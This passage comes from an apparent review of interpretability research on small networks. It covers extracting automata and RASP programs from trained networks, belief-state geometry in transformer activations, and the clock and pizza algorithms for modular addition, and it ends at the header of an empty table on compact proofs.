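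This partly answers Kolen, because the program adds states only when they affect behaviour. The program can also expose mistakes that ordinary testing misses. One network had classified every email address in its test set correctly, but the program found that it accepted strings such as "25.net", which has no @ sign. However, agreement between two approximations does not prove that either matches the network on every string.

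Extraction can also replace the table of transitions with a formula. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and tried to turn each network into a Python program. Their method converts activations into whole numbers or bits, extracts a finite-state machine, and searches for a short formula that produces the same transitions. In binary addition, for example, the state is the digit carried from one column to the next. The transition table has eight rows, one for each combination of two input digits and a carry. The formula that replaces it sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of those three digits are 1. The method recovered a working program for 32 of the tasks.

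For these tasks, the network's state has a very short description, although the tasks were chosen to be simple. An automaton can be the wrong kind of description even for a small network. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learned languages no finite automaton can accept and generalised beyond their training examples. In a typical language of this kind, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An automaton extracted from strings with up to 12 a's has separate states for each count up to 12 and none for 13. The description "count up, then count down" is shorter and closer to what the network does, even though the network's limited precision eventually makes it fail.

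### Extracting automata from transformers

Transformers are harder to treat as automata because they process all the symbols of an input at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a recurrent network to match a transformer's answers and final activations, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. They tested this on 16 regular languages, using transformers trained to classify whether a string belongs to the language.

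The extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string for languages the transformer had learned perfectly. A three-state machine can recognise binary numbers divisible by 3 by keeping the remainder r and replacing it with the remainder of 2r + b after each new digit b. The transformer did no better than guessing on this task, and the extracted automaton, which had around 30 states, agreed with it only 69 per cent of the time.

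Zhang and colleagues take the extra states as evidence that transformers memorise sequences when they fail to find the underlying pattern. They may be right, but an automaton that disagrees with a network on three strings in ten is weak evidence about how the network works, and the extra states could also come from the imitator. Their parity results are also odd, because the extracted automaton matched the transformer on 99.6 per cent of strings, while the imitator it came from matched it on only half.

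*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) added a control relevant to Kolen's objection. A small transformer was trained only on the symbols from a source that moves at random between four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step. After training, a program sorted the transformer's activations into four groups, matched each group with a hidden state, and counted how often the activations moved from one group to another. It then compared these frequencies with the source's true transition probabilities. In the table, zero would be a perfect match, and the last column gives the result with shuffled group labels.

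| How well symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols revealed the state well, the program recovered a good state machine from the trained transformer and nearly the same one from a transformer with random weights. The input evidently contained enough information to recover the machine, and even an untrained network preserved that information. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case.

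In the hardest case the program recovered nothing, although the transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible in all three. Swapping in activations from another sequence gave a consistent result. When the symbols were revealing, activations from a different group changed the output much more than ones from the same group, but when they were not, hardly more. An ideal predictor in the hardest case can't know which of the four states the source is in, so it has to track the probability of each. These probabilities form a belief state, which a four-state machine can't represent.

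### Shortcuts

Even when a transformer behaves exactly like a small automaton, it may not compute its answers the same way. An automaton takes one step per symbol. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of symbols, so it can't carry out one transition per layer. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) worked out what it can do instead.

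One solution combines transitions before applying them. In the parity machine, a 1 means "switch state" and a 0 means "stay". A layer can combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, so that two switches become a stay. The next layer combines the pairs into fours, and seven layers can combine up to 128 symbols. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

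Many automata have even shallower solutions. A single layer can compute parity. Its attention adds up the ones, and the rest of the layer works out whether the total is odd. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 shows that automata can be broken into simple components, much as a whole number can be broken into primes. Liu and colleagues use it to prove that a fixed number of layers is enough for a large class of automata, for inputs of any length. One exception is an automaton that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged in any way. If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no fixed number of layers can handle this automaton for inputs of every length.

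A shortcut saves time but may not save space, because in the general construction the network's width can grow exponentially with the number of states. The weights may then need many more bits than the automaton's table.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with between one and 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 per cent of the answers right on new strings of the same kind. But on parity, the transformers' accuracy fell when the strings contained unusually many or few ones, and it fell sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, remained accurate on both kinds of string.

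Their explanation is that the transformer counts the ones and then relies on what it has learned about each count. A random string of 100 bits has between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8 per cent of the time, so the network has been trained on almost no strings with other totals. The two-state automaton describes the network's answers on typical strings very well, but it is wrong as an explanation and doesn't predict that the network will fail on a string with 90 ones. The description "It counts, then looks up whether the count is odd" is about as short and does predict the failure.

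Liu and colleagues did not fully reverse-engineer these networks, so their evidence for the explanation is mainly the pattern of errors. They also avoided the problem by training transformers to write out the state after each symbol and to pay most attention to recent text. These transformers worked one step at a time, as an automaton does, and handled longer strings perfectly. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) also studies models that write out intermediate steps.

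In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic case by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A finite automaton describes valid directions exactly, with one state for each pair of current junction and destination. The trained models almost always proposed a legal next turn, which could suggest that they had learned the street map.

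The researchers then tested the models using the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, a model with a consistent map should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different junctions, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. The models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a model's directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some crossing over others in impossible ways. The models also performed badly when forced to take detours. Models trained on random walks through the city did better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because random walks cover more of the possible situations.

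A street map is a useful summary of such a model because it predicts most of the model's turns. An accurate copy would also need a long list of the places where the model departs from the map. The source of the data does not guarantee that this list is short.

### Weights as a program

If an automaton describes transformer computation poorly, a language built around the transformer's own operations may do better. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced such a language, RASP, in 2021. On this view, the architecture is a computer and the weights are its program. RASP's "select" operation determines which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. Together, they correspond to attention. Other operations do arithmetic at a single position, as a transformer's MLP layers do.

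A RASP program can find the most frequent letter in a string by weighting all positions equally, averaging them to get each letter's share, and outputting the letter with the largest share. The same program works for strings of any length.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. A transformer built this way has a short description, its RASP program, even if a list of its weights would be long. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled transformers often have more layers than they need, and their attention always selects definite positions instead of spreading over many. Other researchers have translated compiled transformers into networks whose weights look more like those of ordinarily trained networks.

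Recovering a program from trained weights is harder. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this for small transformers trained in the usual way. The method first rewrites the network as an equivalent program in a variant of RASP. This step is exact if layer normalisation, a rescaling operation in each layer, can be replaced by a simpler linear one. The program has separate variables for every route information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

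They then remove parts of the program and keep each cut that leaves the network's answers nearly unchanged. Where possible, they also replace learned matrices with standard ones, such as a matrix that selects positions with the same token as the current position. They count the resulting program as a success if it matches the network's answer at every position that matters on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

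For the most-frequent-letter task, a four-layer transformer was translated into a program of 16,201,616 lines, and a one-layer transformer into a program of 56 lines. Pruning reduced both to three lines. The length of the larger program therefore reflected the translation method, not the complexity of the solution.

Another transformer learned to copy strings in which no token appears twice. In the extracted program, each position first records the token before it. To continue the copy, the program looks for the position whose recorded token matches the current one and outputs the token at that position. If the string is "f k b" and the copy has reached k, the program finds the position that recorded k and outputs the token there, b. The equivalent automaton would need a different state for every possible string.

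Decompilation depended on whether the network had found a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least some networks still worked on the longer strings. The method could decompile these networks but not those that failed on longer strings. Of 14 formal languages on which networks generalised to longer strings, the method worked for nine.

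A three-line program can take more than a few hundred bits to describe, since a line can contain a large matrix or a learned function with no simple formula. The program for sorting a list includes such a function, which the researchers had to interpret from its effect on sample inputs. A program with a 90 per cent match can also be wrong on one input in ten, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about rare cases. Still, for these tasks the programs both explain the network and approximate it, because they come from its own weights and the researchers tested each cut against its outputs.

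Huang and colleagues think an entire language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. But it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. Their copying program has the same structure as induction heads, pairs of attention heads that other researchers have found in real language models. Such a subprogram can repeat a name from earlier in the text, but it can't supply a fact that the text doesn't mention.

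## Do activations track the states of the process that produced the data?

Huang and colleagues work back from a network's weights to a program. When researchers know what process produced the data, they can instead work out what an ideal predictor would have to remember about the past, then look for it in the network's activations. They use computational mechanics, a theory from the study of chaotic systems that the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989.

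### What an ideal predictor has to remember

Computational mechanics groups pasts into causal states, much as the Myhill–Nerode theorem groups strings. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after either one. An ideal predictor has to track which causal state the process is in, and no other information about the past would improve its predictions.

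Suppose a source repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. Two zeros in a row can only be a random bit followed by the 0 that starts the next cycle, so a 1 and then a random bit must follow. Every past that ends in 00 therefore belongs to the same causal state.

This source is a simple hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. For each symbol x, a matrix T^(x) lists the probability of emitting x while moving from state i to state j. The observer's belief state η lists the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After a new symbol x, Bayes' rule changes it to

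η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One example is a source with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it switches state with probability 0.1, then emits a letter. State A emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" otherwise, and state B does the reverse. Before seeing any letters, an observer gives each state a probability of 0.5.

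If the first letter is "a", its joint probability with state A is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and with state B is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of A rises to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The source may then switch states, which lowers the probability of A to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the second letter is also "a", the probability of A becomes 0.592/(0.592 + 0.052), or about 0.92. If the second letter is "b", it becomes 0.148/(0.148 + 0.208), or about 0.42. This is below a half, even though the observer has seen one of each letter, because the newer letter is better evidence about the current state.

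A belief about two states, A and B, is a point on a line from certainty about A to certainty about B. With three states, it is a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. These shapes are called belief simplices. The mixed-state presentation is the machine an ideal observer would run. Its states are belief states, and each new symbol moves it from one to another.

### Three hidden states, infinitely many beliefs

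After one letter from the two-state source, the probability of A is 0.80 or 0.20. After two letters, it is 0.92, 0.58, 0.42 or 0.08, and each further letter can double the number of possible values. An ideal observer may therefore have to distinguish an unlimited number of beliefs about a source with only two states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a three-state source called Mess3. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The resulting state emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

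The update for each of the three letters maps the whole belief triangle onto a smaller triangle nearer that letter's corner. A sequence of two letters gives nine possible smaller triangles, and a sequence of ten gives 3^10 = 59,049. The beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

No finite table can list every state and transition of the machine that predicts Mess3. But the machine can be described in a few lines in a language with arithmetic, because the update formula and two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.85, generate all of its states.

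### The fractal in a transformer's activations

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter from Mess3. It had four layers, about 140,000 weights and a context of ten letters. The researchers looked at its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, which here had 64 entries. They ran the network on every possible input and calculated the ideal observer's belief for each one. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that made

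b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible, where a is the network's final activation and b is the ideal belief.

When they plotted the regression's output, it closely matched the predicted fractal. The match was poor early in training and improved as the network's predictions did. It was also close when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. They then shuffled the beliefs so that each activation was paired with the belief for some other input. The regression now mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from activations unrelated to the beliefs.

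Mess3 is a fairly easy test, however. The probability that the next letter is "a" is about 0.11 + 0.66p, where p is the current probability of state A, so the three next-letter probabilities determine the belief. A network that predicts Mess3 well has to encode those next-letter probabilities in some form in its last layer.

The researchers' other source emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. An ideal observer has 36 belief states, and many of them give the next bit the same probabilities but differ about later bits, so beliefs can be distinguished from next-bit predictions. A regression on all the layers together recovered the beliefs, but no single layer was enough. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the ideal beliefs much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions. R², the share of the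 variation that a fit accounts for, was 0.95 for the ideal beliefs and 0.31 for the predictions.

This is better evidence that the network keeps information it does not need yet. If it discarded a distinction that has no effect on the next bit, it might not be able to predict a later bit. The paper also mentions a hand-built transformer that predicts this source perfectly even though the beliefs are not linearly readable in it. Training evidently tends to produce a linear form that the task does not require.

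For Mess3, the ideal observer's belief summarizes the final activations well, but it doesn't explain how the network computes that belief. The network has only four layers to process ten letters, so it may take a shortcut like the ones Liu and colleagues found for automata.

### Storing the parts separately

Three probabilities that add up to one take two numbers to store, but the count grows quickly if a source has several parts. Twenty parts with three states each have 3^20 joint states, so a belief about all the combinations takes about 3.5 billion numbers. If the parts are independent, an observer can store a separate belief about each one, using only 40 numbers in total, and multiply the probabilities to get the probability of any combination.

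For N parts with d₁, …, d_N states, storing a joint belief over all the parts takes (d₁ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions, while storing a separate belief about each part takes (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). Storing the beliefs separately loses no information as long as each new token changes the belief about each part independently.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer represents a joint belief about several sources or a separate belief about each. They ran five small sources in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and gave each of the 432 possible combinations of symbols its own token. The token numbers did not reveal that each token combined five symbols. A joint belief about the five sources varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs together vary in ten.

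Accounting for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. By the same measure, storing beliefs about each part of the process separately should take ten dimensions, and storing them jointly should take 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for joint storage, but networks with 480 dimensions also stored the beliefs separately. The beliefs about each part took up roughly two dimensions, nearly at right angles to those for the other parts.

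The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. Storing beliefs about the five parts separately now loses information, because the possibility of noise links those beliefs. If a surprising token is noise, the observer should disregard it for all five parts. At every noise level, the networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and only later used more, which improved their predictions. When a fifth of the tokens were random, the networks stayed close to ten dimensions throughout training.

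Training therefore seems to favour separate storage even when it is less accurate, much as it favours simple functions. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to describe activations one piece at a time. But as the paper acknowledges, the belief about each part in these sources corresponds exactly to a prediction of that part's next symbol, so the experiment shows that the network stores the parts separately but not whether it stores beliefs or only predictions.

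### Overwriting a belief

A regression can find a belief in the activations even if the network doesn't use it. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the network uses the belief by changing it. Their data came from two small random machines, called agents, that take turns emitting symbols. Each agent's behaviour depends on its own hidden state and on the other's last symbol. The researchers prove that an observer who sees both agents' symbols can still keep separate beliefs about them if those beliefs start out independent.

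A linear regression on the trained network's activations recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. But when the agents swapped roles, the regression reached at least 0.83 even on an untrained network with random weights. As in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, a good match is weak evidence unless it is compared with the result for an untrained network.

In the test, which they call belief patching, the researchers ran the network on one sequence and edited its activation as if the belief about one agent, but not the other, had come from a different sequence. Bayes' rule gives the prediction that an observer with this mixture of beliefs should make. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's original prediction and that target. Smaller edits moved the prediction part of the way, by about the right amount.

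To make the edit work, the researchers had to find its direction by regressing from beliefs to activations. Regressing from activations to beliefs sometimes picked out directions that tracked the belief but had little effect on the output. A linear readout can therefore be accurate without identifying the directions the network uses.

Patching also worked less well for one kind of source. With one arrangement of the agents, it closed 74 or 90 per cent of the gap, depending on which belief the researchers changed. With the other arrangement, it closed 69 per cent of the gap for one belief. For the other belief, it left the prediction 41 per cent further from the target than no edit did, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why.

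All these edits come after the last layer, where only a rescaling and a final matrix remain before the output. They show that the output depends on the beliefs in the way Bayes' rule requires, but don't test how the earlier layers compute them. Almost all the networks finished training within a hundredth of a bit per prediction of the ideal observer's performance, so a short program that applies Bayes' rule would closely reproduce their behaviour on data from these sources.

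### How one small network weighs evidence

Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that they had not looked for a circuit that performs Bayesian updates. The first question in a progress report by Simplex (2025), the research organisation where several of them work, is how transformers use attention. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) answer this question in detail for networks with only 4,051 weights.

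Their data consist of groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. The cause is + or − with equal probability, and each effect matches it with a fixed probability. There are three such systems, with matching probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own six symbols. When the cause comes last, the network has to infer it from the effects.

With a matching probability of 0.8, one + effect makes a + cause four times as likely as a − cause, and two make it 16 times as likely. If the effects disagree, they cancel out. The logarithm of the odds is convenient here because each effect adds or subtracts the same amount:

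λ = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

Two + effects give 2λ, or about 2.77.

The network's attention roughly averages the vectors for the two symbols instead of adding the evidence, so two equal pieces of evidence give the same value as one. After attention, the activation along the direction that encodes the belief therefore takes only three values, for +, − and a tie.

The extra strength comes from layer normalisation, which divides the activation by its overall size. Each symbol's vector also encodes which of the two effects it represents, and these parts partly cancel in the average. This shrinks the activation, so the network divides by a smaller number and the belief grows.

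The researchers also tested whether this method carried over to a case missing from training. In one of the three systems, they never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. The network still did far better than a random baseline, but its log-odds fell short of 2λ, the correct answer under Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule doesn't predict this error, which occurred because the activation shrank only about two-thirds as much as in the other systems.

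Finally, Mohammadpour and Franke changed the belief direction and measured the predictions for both the cause and the other effect. The two predictions changed together approximately as Bayes' rule requires. For example, if an observer thinks a + cause is 80 per cent likely, the other effect should be + with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This work comes closer to a mechanistic explanation than belief patching does, because it traces the belief from the symbols through attention and normalisation to the output. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

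### From known sources to ordinary text

The researchers in these experiments designed the process that generated the data, but nobody has an equivalent description of the process that generates natural language. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that every collection of token sequences has an HMM that can generate it, if the HMM may have infinitely many states and rules that change over time. The theory therefore applies to text, but it makes no specific prediction about a language model's activations until someone specifies the states.

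The process may also have far too many states for a short description. If a text can repeat a list of random tokens, the process that produces it needs a different causal state for every possible list, just as an automaton would. The descriptions in the small experiments were short because the sources were simple. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about balloons, a language model's activations could track the source of its data perfectly and still have no short description.

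It is also unclear how much of the belief a transformer has to carry forward, since it can attend to earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the theoretical argument is much less direct for transformers and rely on experiments to support it.

They also accept that a belief simplex for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can do this through separate storage, and that training on huge datasets puts them under extreme pressure to use it because they could not otherwise fit much into their activations. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the source of text divides into small parts and that beliefs about each part can stay mostly separate.

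One of Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments gives a reason for doubt. They hid one agent's symbols from the observer, who could then no longer keep the two beliefs separate. An ideal belief needed about 22 dimensions instead of eight to account for 95 per cent of its variation, and trained networks needed about 27, up from an average of 16. Text leaves out most of what its writers saw and did, so it may resemble the version with hidden symbols. If so, describing a model's activations part by part would miss important connections between the parts.

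Experiments with large models have so far avoided the problem by using data from a known source. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) put sequences from HMMs into the prompts of existing language models. Linear regression recovered the ideal beliefs from the models' activations, and changing those activations affected the next-token predictions. But the HMMs had fairly predictable output, and the paper warns that the changes may have affected predictions only through the part of the belief that determines the next token. Large models can apparently infer the states of a simple source from examples, but this does not show that they represent ordinary text in the same way.

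*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to ordinary language by training a model on natural-looking text steered by a hidden variable with eight states. The model's activations encoded a noisy version of the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. The activations of one of the control models did not, but they still predicted the current state better than chance, because the model had already seen the same themes in ordinary text. Predicting the most likely state is therefore a much weaker test than matching the full set of probabilities.

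When researchers did not choose the process that generated the training data, they have to search for belief states that nobody has defined. *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that if the data come from many sources, each source will have its own belief shape, which grows or shrinks with the evidence that the current text comes from that source. A model reading French would have a large shape for French and very small ones for programming languages.

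*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the activations of a model trained on natural text for simplex-shaped patterns that might represent beliefs. But no dataset labels the hidden states of ordinary writing, so the study could not confirm that the patterns represented beliefs about anything in particular.

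## Which small networks have been fully explained?

Small networks that do simple arithmetic allow stricter tests than networks trained on ordinary text, for which nobody can compare a proposed set of belief states with the right answer. Researchers know what an arithmetic network should compute and can often run it on every possible input. The best-studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

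A one-line program can add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so it can reproduce the output of any network that does this task perfectly. There could still be no short explanation of how the network computes that output.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Judging by the sizes of its layers, it has about 227,000 weights. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

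The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found turns numbers into angles. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of w_k·a, where

w_k = 2πk/113.

The whole number k is a frequency. As a goes from 0 to 112, the angle goes around the circle k times. The network then combines the two inputs. If α is the angle for a and β is the angle for b, the angle for a + b is α + β, and school trigonometry gives its cosine and sine:

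cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over several frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles.

This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn. The other frequencies mostly give that wrong answer lower scores. If all five count equally, its total is 1.4, while the correct answer's is 5.

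Much of the evidence for this account comes from the weights. The matrix that turns each number into a vector contains strong waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The matrix that turns the 512 hidden units' activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. Along these directions, the predicted waves in a + b account for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the activations. A formula with five coefficients accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in all 1.4 million scores the network can produce.

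The team also edited the network to test the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, and removing the ten directions from the activations made the network do worse than random guessing. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts that the explanation leaves out seem to harm performance slightly.

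The network had no such short explanation earlier in training. It first memorised its training pairs. The trigonometric mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, although accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Then weight decay, a part of the training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. An explanation of the network after 5,000 passes would have had to cover both the partly formed mechanism and the memorised answers.

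### The pizza algorithm

A slightly different network can solve the same problem in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to give both inputs equal weight. Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which the paper calls the clock, needs to multiply the inputs' cosines and sines, and variable attention can help with that. The networks with fixed attention instead averaged the two inputs' points on the circle.

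A clock face shows why the average is useful. The pairs 1 and 3, and 12 and 4, both add up to 4, and their midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The pair 10 and 6 also adds up to 4, modulo 12, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 modulo 12 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, and each other total has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, which gave the algorithm its name.

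The two algorithms give each answer slightly different scores:

clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for opposite numbers such as 11 and 5, because their midpoint is the centre, which can't be used to find their total. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A network can get these right by using several frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

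With a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that contained several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm, and others that did not arrange the numbers in circles. Knowing the function was not enough to identify the mechanism, as with the odd-or-even networks of He and colleagues.

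### Opening the middle layer

The midpoint of two numbers points in the direction of half their sum, and the MLP layer doubles this angle. Neither account explained how it does so. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every input, which established only that the doubling occurs.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the layer approximates an integral. Each hidden unit computes a wave, sets its negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU), and contributes another wave to the scores. If φ is the position of the unit's wave, and k(a + b)/2 is the angle of the midpoint, then

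∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle and k now stands for the frequency in radians. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each unit supplies one rectangle under the curve, and adding up the units approximates the area, as in a first calculus lesson.

The formula predicts that a unit's outgoing wave is shifted twice as much as its incoming wave. In the trained network, the two shifts fitted this relationship with an R² above 0.99, and the results held for another 150 transformers. One integral therefore replaced a list of the layer's outputs for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

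### One account of both algorithms?

Mathematicians have a much older way to break modular addition into parts. If a whole number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that there is only one such number, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and their product is 91. A computer can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then combining the results.

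A prime such as 59 or 113 can't be split up this way. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks use an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the only number in every group. At frequency 14 in the network of Nanda and colleagues, for example, answers that differ by eight belong to the same group, and the other frequencies separate them. On this account, clock and pizza are two ways to carry out the same algorithm.

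The theory also says how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random from those available modulo n, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for n = 113 and 12 for n = 1,000,000. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of n. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the activations in many networks with fitted waves, accuracy often stayed at 100 per cent.

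In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They examined the inputs to the hidden units, just before ReLU, in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs at one frequency formed the same flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Yip and colleagues had already noticed that some supposed pizza networks give clock-like scores, because they use a second frequency, twice the first, to handle nearly opposite numbers.

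If this is right, the clock account gets an intermediate step wrong. Nanda and colleagues' tests could easily miss the mistake, because they mostly checked whether waves in a + b were present after the middle layer, not how the network produced them.

The shared account is short partly because it summarises a family of mechanisms and leaves out how each network carries out the steps. Explaining one network still requires those details. The account also does not explain why a network with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding uses about n/2 frequencies, while adding either an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know the reason.

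Theorists have since proved that the wave solution works in idealised networks whose weights are waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that, if the waves are cosines in random positions, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the network gets wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for square waves. It is less clear why training arrives at such a solution, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the theory of the task as still incomplete.

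### Proofs as a test of explanations

The history of research on modular addition suggests that an explanation can pass many tests and still have gaps. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can assess a mechanistic explanation wherever it came from and rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

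Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The simplest program runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding and takes a very long time. A program that always returns zero is fast, and its guarantee is true but useless. A good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees a number close to the true accuracy.

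"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" examines 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent. The head gives far more attention to larger numbers, and the network copies the number that gets the most attention to its output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 60 gets about 800,000 times as much attention as 49 when both appear in the same list.

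There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. A shorter proof can use the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on every list that contains only the largest number, the last number and one other value from the original list, it must also be right on the original list, so the program has far fewer cases to check. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and use the worst case for the remainder.

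| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
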